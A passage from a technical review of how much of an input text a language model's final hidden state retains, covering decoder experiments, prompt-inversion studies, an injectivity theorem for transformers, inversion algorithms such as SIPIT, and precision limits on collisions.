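The decoder needs an input at every position, but copying the last-token state to all of them works badly for Transformers. Badger and Neligeorge (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, suspected that the decoder could not tell the copies apart well enough, and training went much better when each position received a different part of the vector. For a vector $z$ of 512 numbers, the first position gets numbers 1 to 256, the second gets 2 to 257, and so on. The window wraps around at the end, so position 300 gets numbers 300 to 512 followed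 by 1 to 43. A learned matrix $W$, the same for all positions, turns each window into a full-length vector:

$$u_n = W\,(z_n, z_{n+1}, \dots, z_{n+255}) + b$$

The decoder produces all the tokens at once from these vectors. It doesn't take its own output as input, so it can't use a recovered "So long and" to help predict "thanks".

Badger ran the test on Transformers and on masked mixers. In place of attention, each layer of a mixer has one learned weight for every pair of positions and uses it for every text:

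$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\,x_j$$

Leaving out the later positions makes the mixer causal, as it does in attention. With 512 positions, each layer has 131,328 of these weights. A Transformer can attend to the previous mention of a name wherever it occurs, but a mixer gives position 40 the same weight whether it holds a name or a comma. Badger expected mixers to keep more of the input, because attention favours some tokens at the expense of others.

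### Results for small models

The Transformers and mixers each had eight layers and trained on educational web pages. The last-token state had 512 numbers in the Transformers and 1,024 in the mixers because Badger matched the two designs by the memory they need. The table gives the decoder's average loss per token and its token accuracy on new 512-token texts.

| Frozen model | Transformer loss (nats) | Transformer accuracy | Mixer loss (nats) | Mixer accuracy |
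|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 6.643 | 4.67% | 5.937 | 4.67% |
| Trained on next-token prediction | 6.214 | 5.01% | 5.815 | 5.48% |
| Next-token prediction, then retrieval | 6.380 | 5.29% | 5.594 | 5.45% |
| Autoencoder, with a new decoder | 2.935 | 33.5% | 0.435 | 76.96% |
| Autoencoder, with its own decoder (not frozen) | 2.73 | 43.3% | 0.292 | 91.84% |

For the Transformer autoencoder with a new decoder, Badger reports a loss of 2.935 and an entropy ratio of 0.624. One of these must be wrong, since that loss gives a ratio of 1 − 2.935/9.03, or 0.675. The other ratios in Badger's table match their losses. The error doesn't affect the comparison with causal models, since both 0.624 and 0.675 are well above the causal models' ratios of 0.31 and 0.356.

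Next-token training slightly improved the decoder's accuracy, by the equivalent of about two tokens per text for the Transformer and four for the mixer. This gain is very small compared with the gain from training an autoencoder, but there is no sign that next-token training removes information about the input from the last-token state.

The loss improved more clearly than the accuracy, by 0.43 nats per token for the Transformer and 0.12 for the mixer. The Transformer's total gain of 220 nats over 512 tokens can overstate how much information training added about the text, because the decoder predicts each position separately and the same fact can help at many positions. For example, if the vector encodes that a text is about cooking, the decoder can give "oven" and "butter" a higher probability everywhere. Identifying one of 1,000 equally common topics takes only 6.9 nats but could lower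 the loss at all 512 positions. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the topic and style of the text, which would explain why the decoder still gets so few exact tokens right.

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, found that training has the opposite effect on the trace of a distant passage, making it fade faster. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, each followed by the same human-written text, and measured how far apart the hidden states were as the text went on. The difference shrank roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$, where *t* is the number of tokens into the shared text. Beyond the first layers, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models and 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained ones. The difference after 1,024 tokens is 8% of what it was after 16 tokens if α is 0.6, and 23% if α is 0.35.

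The two results are compatible, because Xiang follows one passage as more text comes after it, while Badger averages over the whole text, including the most recent tokens. A trained model may keep more about the topic and the last few words than an untrained one, but still lose the wording of a distant prompt faster.

### Results for larger, ready-made models

Badger then repeated the test on three models that other developers had trained. BERT large has about five times as many parameters as the small Transformers, Qwen 3 0.6B has nine times as many, and a one-billion-parameter Llama has 14 times as many. Training the last two took more than 1,000 times as much computation as training the small Transformers. The table gives token accuracy for texts of four lengths, taken from web pages unless otherwise noted.

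| Model | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | 40.2% | 11.6% | 6.6% | 5.96% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 35.7% | 12.7% | 6.62% | 5.61% |
| Llama 1B | 34.8% | 11.2% | 6.0% | 5.30% |
| BERT large, mathematical text | 72.3% | 26.8% | 12.6% | 9.6% |

At 512 tokens, the larger models do barely better than the small ones. The decline with length looks smaller in tokens than in percentages. The decoders for the untrained models apparently got 4.67% of tokens right just by writing the most common token everywhere. After subtracting that baseline, Qwen's decoder recovered about 5.0 tokens out of 16, 5.1 out of 64, 5.0 out of 256 and 4.8 out of 512. Llama's numbers fall from 4.8 to 3.2, and BERT's range from 4.4 to 6.6.

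These are rough estimates, since the 4.67% comes from a different tokenizer. But they suggest that a decoder can recover only a few tokens from the last-token state, however long the text is. We would expect this if the state only has to support one prediction. Badger doesn't report which tokens the decoders got right, so it is unclear whether they come mainly from the end of the text.

Part of the decline may come from how the decoders were trained. Badger trained each one on the same total number of tokens, so the decoder for 16-token texts learned from 32 times as many texts as the one for 512-token texts. A decoder with fewer examples has less opportunity to learn how the vectors relate to the words.

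BERT, a non-causal model trained to fill in missing words, scores about as low as Qwen and Llama. Additional training for retrieval didn't help the small models much. The weakness is therefore not specific to next-token prediction. None of these kinds of training requires a model to reconstruct the text from a single vector, as autoencoder training does.

Badger tested mathematical texts to see whether less varied input is easier to recover. BERT's accuracy was much higher on these texts, and at 16 tokens guessing can't explain it. At 512 tokens, guessing might explain a good part of the 9.6% accuracy, because the most common symbols in mathematical writing could be more frequent than the most common tokens on web pages. An untrained model tested on the same texts would provide a baseline, but Badger doesn't report one.

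### Recovering prompts from output probabilities

Earlier research had recovered much more. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried to reconstruct a hidden prompt from a model's next-token probabilities. For Llama 2 7B, these form a list of 32,000 numbers. They took the logarithms, split the list into 42 pieces and turned each piece into a vector. They then trained T5, a pretrained language model with 222 million parameters, to write out the prompt from these vectors. The training data were about 2.3 million instructions and questions like those people give chatbots.

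The method recovered 27% of new prompts exactly, and its average token F1 score across all prompts was 78%. Token F1 combines the share of recovered tokens that were in the prompt with the share of the prompt's tokens that were recovered, and ignores token order.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, showed that these probabilities contain essentially the same information as the last-token state. Let *h* be that state and $w_i$ the row of the unembedding matrix for token *i*. The sum in the softmax function is the same for every token, so it cancels when one subtracts one log probability from another:

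$$\ln p_i - \ln p_V = (w_i - w_V)\cdot h$$

In the toy example with four tokens, the log probabilities of "all" and "that" differ by ln(0.44/0.08), or 1.7, which is also the difference between their scores of 1.2 and −0.5. Each difference gives one linear equation for the entries of *h*. With as many independent equations as entries, anyone who knows the unembedding matrix can solve for the whole vector. Someone without the matrix can still recover the vector up to a linear transformation. So Morris and colleagues were in effect decoding the same vector that Badger later tested.

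Nazir and colleagues used this to replace the 32,000 probabilities with a much shorter vector. With one such vector per prompt, they recovered 27.0% of prompts to Llama 2 exactly and 24.3% of those to its chat version, so the shorter vector worked at least as well as the full list. They also report recovering 51% of prompts to the chat version exactly, but this used the probabilities at 64 successive steps of the model's answer, and models tend to repeat or paraphrase their prompts as they write. The 51% therefore measures recovery from many last-token states together, and only the single-step results are comparable with Badger's.

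Even so, recovering a quarter of prompts exactly is hard to reconcile with a last-token state that keeps only a few words. Badger attributes the difference to the prompts being short and similar to each other. Morris and colleagues capped them at 64 tokens, and the collections they used had average prompt lengths between 7 and 32 words. Many prompts followed a standard form, such as a question with a list of answer options, so a decoder could fill in much of the wording once it had identified the form. On prompts from other sources, the single-step method of Nazir and colleagues exactly recovered only 9.1% of requests for computer code and 4.1% of a set of conversational prompts.

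The decoder's errors suggest what the state preserves. Morris and colleagues' decoder reconstructed a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* and the Nobel Prize as one about J. D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize. In another experiment, the researchers inserted personal details into prompts. On one of the two test sets, the decoder recovered 87% of countries but only 6% of first names and 1% of last names. Countries are easier to guess because there are few of them, but a country also tends to affect what comes next more than a surname does.

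Some of the recoverable information contributes very little to next-token prediction. On average, the 1,000 most likely tokens accounted for 98% of the probability. Yet when Morris and colleagues kept only those tokens in a smaller version of the experiment, the reconstruction's BLEU score, which measures overlap in words and short phrases, fell from 38.5 to 21.4. They also replaced one word near the start of each of 100 Wikipedia passages with a synonym. Far from the replaced word, the KL divergence between the predictions for the original and edited passages could fall towards zero, but the exact probabilities still differed when stored at 16-bit precision. A last-token state can therefore contain information about earlier words that makes almost no difference to the loss, and a decoder trained on enough similar prompts can sometimes use it.

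### How much text fits into one vector

A last-token state might hold little text because a single vector has no room for more. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much text one vector can hold. They froze a language model and placed an extra vector in front of each text. They then adjusted that vector by gradient descent, separately for each text, until the model predicted nearly every token correctly.

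With a single vector, Llama 3.1 8B reconstructed texts of up to 1,568 tokens at 99% accuracy, and Llama 3.2 1B reconstructed up to 512. At each step the model also had the correct earlier tokens, so it could have predicted some of the text without the vector. Kuratov and colleagues therefore counted how many more tokens each model got right with the vector than without it. The difference was about 1,094 tokens for the larger model and 426 for the smaller. They also tested sequences of random words, where knowing the language helps little. One vector was still enough to reconstruct 792 tokens with the larger model and 316 with the smaller.

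A vector in the 1B model can hold at most 1,931 arbitrary tokens by the kind of count that Jelassi and colleagues made, which divides the vector's 2,048 × 16 bits by about 17 bits per token. The optimised vectors stayed well below this limit, but they held far more than Badger's decoders recovered from last-token states. For 512-token texts and a Llama of about the same size, the optimised vectors scored 99% and Badger's decoders scored 5.3%.

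The two scores measure different things. The optimised vector is an input to the bottom of the network, whereas the last-token state comes out at the top. Finding the optimised vector also took a separate search for each text, while a model normally computes its hidden states in one pass with fixed weights. Good vectors might therefore exist that no model could compute that way.

Badger's autoencoders answer most of this objection. On 256-token texts, a Transformer autoencoder recovered 95.4% of tokens and a mixer recovered 99.6%. The Transformer computed its vector of 512 numbers in a single pass and took it from the same place as a causal model's last-token state. When Badger tried to train mixers on random tokens, they learned nothing, so the autoencoders must use regularities in language to compress the text rather than simply storing one token in each number.

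At 512 tokens, the Transformer autoencoder's accuracy was only 43%. It is apparently hard to train small Transformers to pack that many tokens into one vector, or to unpack them. But 43% is still more than eight times the accuracy for the causal model of the same width, and capacity can't explain a difference that large.

### Would a stronger decoder find more?

Badger's decoders for the small models had a modest size and budget, and they produced every token at once. A pretrained model that generates one token at a time might do better, since it has learned which words go together. *Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) tried this with last-token states from models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. A small trained network, the adapter, converts the state into several vectors, which a frozen language model takes as input in place of tokens and uses to generate the text.

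On 16-token passages from Wikipedia, the reconstructions scored between 0.46 and 0.64 on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words they share with the original in any order, and between 0.25 and 0.42 for pairs of neighbouring words. Badger's 35 to 40% for 16 tokens counts only tokens in exactly the right position, so the two studies seem to agree fairly well despite their different decoders. Recovery of individual tokens declined for longer passages, as in Badger's tests, but the general meaning was preserved better.

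A larger decoder made no clear difference. With states from Mistral 7B, the ROUGE-1 score was 0.52 with Llama decoders of 3 and 8 billion parameters, and 0.48, 0.47 and 0.51 with Qwen decoders of 14, 32 and 72 billion. Training the decoder as well as the adapter raised the score by only 0.03. This is good evidence that the decoder's limited language ability isn't the main cause of Badger's low scores.

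It is weaker evidence about how hard the states are to read. In most of these experiments only the adapter could learn to read the state, and a larger language model behind it can't restore what the adapter has lost. Morris and colleagues instead trained the entire decoder, and increasing its size from 60 million to 738 million parameters raised the BLEU score from 38.5 to 47.8. The smaller decoder had evidently missed text that the probabilities contained, and the larger one may have missed some too.

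More training with the same decoder would probably not change Badger's results much, because the loss levelled off. The method also worked well on vectors from mixer autoencoders, so producing all the tokens at once is not a major obstacle in itself. But autoencoders are the easier case, so a causal model's state may well contain more than the 5% that this type of decoder recovered.

The size of the model that produces the state seems to matter less. Morris and colleagues decoded the outputs of four versions of GPT-2, with 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters, and the BLEU scores were all between 38 and 40. Zhao and colleagues got 0.46 for a Llama with 3 billion parameters and 0.48 for one with 8 billion. This fits the expectation that larger models won't necessarily keep much more of the input in the state, since they still make only one prediction from it. None of these studies trained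 a decoder for a model with more than 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for today's leading models.

### The choice of the last layer

Badger tested only the last layer, where training never rewards a hidden state for keeping information that a later position could use. Zhao and colleagues tried several layers and found that the best one was often much lower: layer 10 of 32 for Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 of 32 for Mistral 7B and layer 9 of 28 for Llama 3.2 3B. The exception was Gemma 7B, which scored highest of the four models and did best at layer 26 of 28. Testing only the last layer may therefore underestimate what a model keeps at its final position, by an amount that seems to depend on the model.

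Names may be easier to recover from these layers than from the output probabilities. GPT-4.1 mini rated how well the reconstructions preserved the people, places and other entities in the original, with average ratings between 0.64 and 0.75 out of 1. Morris and colleagues, who worked from the output probabilities, recovered almost no surnames. But the difference can't be attributed to the layer alone, because the texts and scoring also differed, and a name in a 16-token passage is always close to the end.

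Even at the best layer, the decoders recovered only about half to two thirds of the words in a 16-token passage. A different layer might therefore raise Badger's scores for short texts, but it is unlikely to bring the 5% score for 512 tokens close to an autoencoder's. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* shows that whole prompts can be recovered exactly, but its algorithm works through the hidden states of every position in turn.

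## Different inputs give different hidden states

A causal language model almost surely gives two different texts different last-token states, even if the texts differ in a single word. Giorgos Nikolaou and colleagues prove this in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They show that the probability of any collision, where two texts have exactly the same state, is zero both before and after training.

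To state it precisely, let $r(s;\theta)$ be the last-token state for text *s* in a network with weights θ. Training starts from random weights and reaches $\theta_T$ after *T* steps of gradient descent. Then, with probability one,

$$s \ne s' \;\Longrightarrow\; r(s;\theta_T) \ne r(s';\theta_T)$$

for all texts of up to *K* tokens, where *K* is the longest input the model accepts. The starting weights must come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian. The number of steps must be finite, and each step size must lie between 0 and 1. Every component of the network must also be real-analytic, which means that near any point it equals a convergent power series. Polynomials, exponentials and the usual smooth activation functions qualify.

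### A collision takes an exact coincidence

Imagine a tiny network that reads two tokens. The token A has the number *a* as its embedding and B has the number *b*. The last-token state is the embedding of the second token plus *w* times the embedding of the first, so "AB" gives *b* + *wa* and "BA" gives *a* + *wb*. The difference between them is

$$(b + wa) - (a + wb) = (b-a)(1-w)$$

The two texts give the same hidden state only if *a* = *b* or *w* = 1. If we treat the three weights as coordinates of a point in space, each equation describes a plane. A plane has no volume, so a random point has zero probability of landing on it.

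A real network has billions of weights and a more complicated formula, but the same reasoning applies. Each component is real-analytic, and so is anything built from such components by adding, multiplying, dividing or feeding one into another. The squared distance between the last-token states of two given texts is therefore a real-analytic function of the weights. If such a function is zero throughout some region with positive volume, it is zero everywhere. So two given texts collide either for every setting of the weights or only on a set of weight settings with zero volume ("measure zero").

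ReLU, an activation function that outputs zero for every negative input, doesn't have this property. If a network multiplied the inputs 1 and 2 by *w* and passed the results through ReLU, both inputs would give the same output, zero, for every negative *w*.

To show that two texts don't collide at every setting, the proof needs only one setting where their states differ. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one by hand. If the texts differ in their last token or in length, they switch off the layers, so that the last-token state is just an embedding plus a position vector, and choose these vectors so that the sums differ. If the texts differ earlier, as in "So long and thanks for" and "Too long and thanks for", they set one attention head so that almost all the attention from "for" goes to the first position where the texts differ, and the head copies that position's token into the last-token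 state. The network only has to exist for the proof to work, even though it would be useless for predicting text.

This argument covers one pair of texts. It extends to all pairs because a model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length accepts only finitely many texts, and the union of finitely many sets with zero volume also has zero volume.

### Training does not steer the weights into a collision

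Training moves the weights away from their random starting point, and it might conceivably move them onto a collision. One step of gradient descent with step size η is the map

$$\phi(\theta) = \theta - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

The determinant of this map's derivative measures how much the step stretches or shrinks a small region of weight space. It is real-analytic and not zero everywhere, so it is zero only on a set of zero volume. Elsewhere the step can shrink a small region, but not to zero volume. The weights therefore still have a density after the step, and the probability that they cause a collision is still zero. The same argument applies to any finite number of steps, including when training uses small batches of text, whatever the batches contain.

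Suppose the loss in the tiny network is ½(*w* − 1)², which is lowest at *w* = 1, the weight where "AB" and "BA" collide. Each gradient descent step of size η multiplies the distance between *w* and 1 by 1 − η. With η = 0.1 and a start at *w* = 2, 100 steps bring *w* to about 1.00003, where the two texts have different but nearly identical states. With η = 1, a single step would move *w* to 1 from any starting value. The condition on step sizes excludes collapses of this kind.

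The theorem therefore sets no minimum difference between hidden states. It also assumes exact real numbers. Rounding this weight to 16 bits would make it exactly 1, and the two texts would give the same hidden state.

*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) proves a similar result for every layer and for a broader class of optimisers. The proof requires the distribution of the weights to keep a density, so it excludes some common practices that can prevent this, including gradient clipping and low-precision weight updates.

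A network with random weights already satisfies the theorem, and the proof works for any smooth training loss, not just next-token prediction. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that predicting the next token rewards a model for keeping its input.

It does, however, qualify one of Badger's premises. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the result from last-token states to next-token probabilities. The added step is finding one unembedding matrix that gives two different texts different top-scoring tokens. In exact arithmetic, different texts almost surely give different probabilities, so the task becomes many-to-one only when someone picks a single token.

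### The search for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models, including GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They sampled 100,000 prompts from four public datasets, computed the last-token states and compared every pair, about 5 billion in all. They counted any distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none at any layer they examined.

The distances typically grew with depth. At the last layer, the smallest was 0.620 for Llama, 1.274 for Mistral and 9.020 for Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. However, the paper gives different values for the same models, 1.274, 1.136 and 8.780, when it compares them with versions that have lower-precision weights. The value 1.274 appears in both sets, but for different models. A copying error or a different sample of prompts might explain the mismatch. Even the smallest of these values is 620,000 times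 the threshold, so the mismatch doesn't affect the main finding. It does affect the paper's claim that low-precision weights more than double the smallest distance, which its own 4-bit figures for Llama and Mistral contradict.

In a second test, the researchers took the ten prompts with the closest states and extended each by one token, trying every token in the vocabulary. They report comparing more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision. For Gemma 3, whose vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens, comparing each prompt's continuations only with one another gives that number of pairs. If the researchers compared them this way, the two texts in each pair differed only in their last token, which is the easiest difference for a last-token state to reflect.

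Two prompts drawn at random differ almost everywhere, so the 5 billion comparisons were probably easy too. A harder test would change one early word in a long text and keep everything after it the same. The closest evidence comes from Xiang, who found that shared passages weakened the trace of an earlier prompt but did not erase it, and from the synonym experiment of Morris and colleagues.

The distances may grow with depth because the hidden states themselves become longer vectors in later layers. To correct for this, von Strauss divided the distances by the average vector length at each layer, in Llama 3 and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The separation between the closest texts then stayed roughly the same from layer to layer. It was also fairly stable for texts of 16 to 512 tokens. In a small GPT-2 that von Strauss trained from scratch, it stayed at about 0.2 throughout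 training, so next-token training did not noticeably change it.

A second measure did shrink as texts got longer. It divides the distance between two states by the number of positions at which the texts differ:

$$\frac{\|r(s)-r(s')\|}{\text{number of differing tokens}}$$

Von Strauss concludes from this that models are more contractive on long texts, meaning that each changed token moves the state less. But the pairs were mostly unrelated texts, which differ at nearly every position. If the states of two unrelated 16-token texts are 0.5 apart and the texts differ at 15 positions, the ratio is 0.033, while for two 512-token texts with the same distance between states and 490 differing positions, it is 0.001. The ratio falls with length even when the distance between states stays the same, so it can't show how far changing a single token in a long text moves the state.

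### Recovering a text one token at a time

If different texts have different hidden states, then the states in principle determine the text. Nikolaou and colleagues developed an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the text from the states. It needs the model's weights and the hidden states of all positions at one layer. An attacker might get the states from a leaked cache or from a service that splits a model across several computers.

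The SIPIT algorithm relies on a causal model computing each hidden state only from the current and earlier tokens. Suppose the text is "So long and thanks for". The hidden state at position 1 depends only on "So", so the algorithm tries tokens from the vocabulary until one produces that state. It then keeps "So" fixed and tries "So the", "So far", "So long" and so on until the state at position 2 matches. It repeats this for each remaining position.

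Searching one position at a time takes far fewer checks than trying whole texts. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 3.2 × 10²³ possible five-token texts. SIPIT has to check at most 50,257 candidates at each position, or 251,285 in total for a five-token text. It usually needs far fewer, because it uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first.

The researchers tested it on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, 90 of them meaningful sentences and 10 made of random tokens. For comparison, they ran the search without gradient guidance and tried Hard Prompts, an earlier gradient-based method for finding prompts.

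| Method | Average time per prompt | Token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SIPIT | 28 seconds | 100% |
| The same search without gradient guidance | 3,890 seconds | 100% |
| Hard Prompts | 6,133 seconds | 0% |

SIPIT's search time varied widely, with a standard deviation of 36 seconds. On longer prompts of up to 200 tokens, the search took only slightly longer with last-layer states than with first-layer states.

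SIPIT recovered random tokens as well as sentences, so it can't have relied on guessing likely words the way trained decoders do. This is strong evidence that the hidden states of all positions together preserve the input, even at the last layer. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that anyone who stores or transmits these states should protect them like the original text, which seems right.

But SIPIT needs less than 16 bits of information from each hidden state. When it reaches position 20, it has already recovered the first 19 tokens, so it uses the state there only to identify which of the 50,257 possible tokens is at that position. SIPIT would work just as well if each hidden state held only its own token, so its success is not evidence that any single state holds the earlier text in a readable form.

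### Recovery from the last-token state alone

Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem makes exact recovery from the last-token state possible only in principle, and they leave designing an efficient algorithm for it to future work.

Some later papers overlook this distinction. For example, Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, defines a symbol for the last-token state and then says SIPIT reconstructs the input from that state in time proportional to the text's length. Zhao and colleagues, who trained adapters to read single last-token states, correctly contrast exact recovery from a set of hidden states with their own question of how much one state retains.

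Someone who has only the last-token state can't check the first token on its own, because they have no earlier states to compare it with. The obvious method is to try whole texts, but each additional token multiplies the search time by 50,257. The unguided search above took about 194 seconds per token, or roughly 130 candidates a second if it tried half the vocabulary on average. At that speed, finding a two-token text from its last-token state would take about four months, and a three-token text more than 15,000 years. Faster hardware would shorten these times but wouldn't change how fast they grow with length.

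A gradient-based search might avoid trying every text, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will find the right one. Badger's gradient-based search failed on texts of 512 tokens.

### Later methods for exact recovery

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski looked at where such searches go wrong. They also used GPT-2 Small and the last-layer states of all positions, but at each position their algorithm first adjusts a vector of arbitrary numbers until the resulting hidden state matches the target. It tests real tokens only after that, looking up the nearest ones in the embedding table and trying them one by one.

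With 1,000 adjustment steps and up to 2,000 nearby tokens to test, this method recovered 66.9% of ten-token web texts exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 tokens, it recovered 97.5%. When it chose a wrong token, the right one was usually close by in the embedding table, so the errors came mainly from the search and not from information missing from the hidden states. On a set of 100 texts, SIPIT's released code recovered every text and took 0.65 seconds per token, while the 2,000-step version of the new method took 30.6 seconds.

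Of the 542 tokens that the 1,000-step version got wrong, 417 began with a space, which in GPT-2's vocabulary marks the start of a word. The most frequent failures included "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute this to common words lying close together in the embedding table, where a small error is enough to select a neighbour. Names, technical terms and digits have fewer close neighbours, and the method recovered them almost perfectly. This would mean that the most sensitive parts of a text are the easiest to recover.

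The explanation is plausible, but the counts alone don't prove it. Common words and tokens that start with a space make up much of any English text, so they would top a list of failures even if every token were equally hard. One error can also cause others, because a wrong token changes all the later hidden states that the algorithm computes. About 149 of the 450 texts contained an error, and those texts averaged 3.6 errors each. Failure rates for each token, counting only the first error in a text, would be more informative.

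An attacker can tell when the method has failed, because only the correct token reproduces the hidden state almost perfectly. By the end of a text, the accumulated mismatch between the reproduced and original states was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for successful ones. Even a wrong token with a very similar embedding produced a clearly different state, which fits the theorem.

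Recovery from all positions also works on larger models. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan, Wang et al., 2026) studied services where a user's device runs the first few layers and sends the hidden states to a server, which runs the rest. Its method, ActInv, adjusts the vectors for all positions at once over 2,000 steps, then replaces each with the nearest token. It was tested on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters and Falcon3 models with 1 to 10 billion, using general questions that averaged 36 tokens and medical questions that averaged 112. ActInv recovered at least 98% of the tokens for every Qwen3 model and between 92% and 99% for Falcon3.

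Fan and colleagues overstate the case when they describe ActInv as inheriting the theorem's guarantee of exact recovery. The theorem covers sequences of real tokens, but ActInv searches among arbitrary vectors, some of which could produce the same hidden states without corresponding to any text. The search may also stop before it finds a match. In addition, the server in the split design receives hidden states from near the bottom of the network, where they should be easier to decode.

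Fan and colleagues also argue that ActInv scales better. For a text of *n* tokens, they estimate that its attention computation grows as $n^2$ per round of adjustments, while SIPIT's total grows as $n^3$. The $n^3$ figure assumes that SIPIT reprocesses all earlier tokens at every position. Those tokens are already fixed, so an implementation could cache their keys and values and avoid most of this work.

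### Long texts must collide on a real computer

Computers store hidden states with limited precision, so a last-token state can take only finitely many values. A vector of 4,096 numbers, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, takes up 65,536 bits at 16 bits per number. It therefore has at most $2^{65{,}536}$ possible values. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, choosing one token takes $\log_2 128{,}256$, or about 17 bits. Texts of *n* tokens outnumber the possible vectors once

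$$n > \frac{65{,}536}{\log_2 128{,}256} \approx 3{,}862$$

Some texts longer than roughly 3,900 tokens must therefore share a last-token state, whatever the model's weights are. At 128,000 tokens, there are more than $2^{2{,}100{,}000}$ texts for every possible state. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a vector of exact real numbers has infinitely many possible values.

Nearly all of these texts are meaningless strings of tokens. If ordinary prose carried about 3 bits per token, two prose texts would not have to share a state until they were about 22,000 tokens long. Sampling is also very unlikely to find a collision. If states were spread evenly over all possible vectors, a collision would become likely only after about $2^{32{,}768}$ texts, and the experiments used 100,000. Real states aren't spread evenly, so a vector's usable capacity is less than 65,536 bits, but nobody has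 measured how much less.

The limit applies to a single vector but not to the hidden states of all positions together, because each new token adds another 65,536 bits.

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, count in the same way to limit what a model can write. Suppose a model receives *m* input vectors of width *d*, whose entries lie between −*r* and *r*, and cannot distinguish values closer than ε. If it always picks the most likely token, it can produce at most

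$$\left(1+\frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}$$

different texts. With one vector of 4,096 entries and 65,536 distinguishable values for each, this gives the same limit of 3,862 tokens. Meyer and colleagues report that their bound is within a factor of ten of what models achieve in practice. The bound covers the kind of experiment that Kuratov and colleagues ran, where a search found one input vector that made a model write out a long text.

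Coarser rounding can also produce collisions in ordinary text. Von Strauss took last-token states computed at 16 bits and rounded each number to 8 or 4 bits. There were still no collisions at 8 bits, but at 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers.

Whether rounding is safe depends on how far apart the closest states are. If their distance is *m*, two states can each move by anything less than *m*/2 without meeting. Rounding to steps of size δ moves each number by at most δ/2, and therefore moves a vector of *d* numbers by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\delta/2$. So there can be no collision if

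$$\delta < \frac{m}{\sqrt{d}}$$

For a vector of 4,096 numbers, the steps must be smaller than *m*/64 to rule out a collision. This rule is cautious because it allows for the worst possible error in every number, so larger steps don't necessarily cause a collision.

The 4-bit collisions partly reflect the rounding method. Von Strauss used one step size for each layer, based on the largest number in that layer's states. If that number is 30, the step size at 4 bits is 2 × 30/15, or 4, and every number between −2 and 2 becomes zero. A few extreme values can therefore turn most of the vector into zeros. Von Strauss acknowledges this and suggests that separate step sizes for different entries might do less damage. Nikolaou and colleagues instead lowered the precision of the weights. This is a different test because the model still computes hidden states with many possible values.

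### Why a distinct state can still be unreadable

The theorem is compatible with Badger's finding that decoders recover only about 5% of a 512-token text from its last-token state, because a state can be unique to its text without making the text easy to recover. SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a 256-bit code, is a rough analogy. Nobody has found two files with the same code, and anyone who has the right file can confirm that it matches, but the code is of no practical use for reconstructing a long file that one doesn't have. Unlike SHA-256, a last-token state isn't designed to hide its text, and decoders do recover some of it, especially when the text is short.

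In exact arithmetic, the theorem applies to Badger's untrained Transformer just as it does to a trained one, so each text has its own last-token state. But its decoder recovered almost nothing, and next-token training barely helped, while a new decoder for an autoencoder of the same size recovered a third of the tokens. The theorem can't explain this gap because it shows only that the states differ, not how easily a decoder can use the differences.

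Very small differences may be part of the reason. In the tiny network, the states for "AB" and "BA" differ by 0.00003 times the difference between the two embeddings. This satisfies the theorem, but a decoder would have to detect that difference among much larger differences between other texts. It would also have to learn from a limited number of examples which small difference corresponds to which wording.

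Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe or an inversion method fails, missing information is not the cause. For exact real numbers, this follows from the theorem. For 16-bit numbers and texts of many thousands of tokens, the counting argument shows that the conclusion can't hold for every text. For shorter texts, it doesn't refute Badger, whose standard is recovery with a feasible amount of computation. Only an efficient method for reading long texts from the last-token state alone would overturn Badger's result, and SIPIT isn't designed to do that.

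## What probes recover, layer by layer

A probe is trained on a narrow task, such as identifying one particular token from a hidden state. Researchers train a separate probe for each layer and compare the results, which shows how the contents of a position change between the embedding table and the prediction. The score of a decoder trained to reproduce a whole text from one hidden state doesn't show which tokens are easy to read or at which layer.

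### The token at its own position

The simplest target for a probe is the token at the hidden state's own position. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, compared how three training objectives affect information about that token. They trained the same architecture on the same data as a causal language model, a masked model (which fills in missing words, like BERT) and a translation system, whose encoder they examined.

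"The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer" (Voita et al., 2019) estimated the mutual information between a hidden state and its input token. For each layer, the study collected 5 million states belonging to the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorted them into 10,000 clusters of similar vectors, and calculated how much a state's cluster reveals about its token. In the causal model, this amount fell from layer to layer while information about the next token rose. In the translation encoder it fell much less, probably because the decoder still needs information about the words to translate. In the masked model it fell and then recovered in the top two layers, where the model has to predict the token at the same position.

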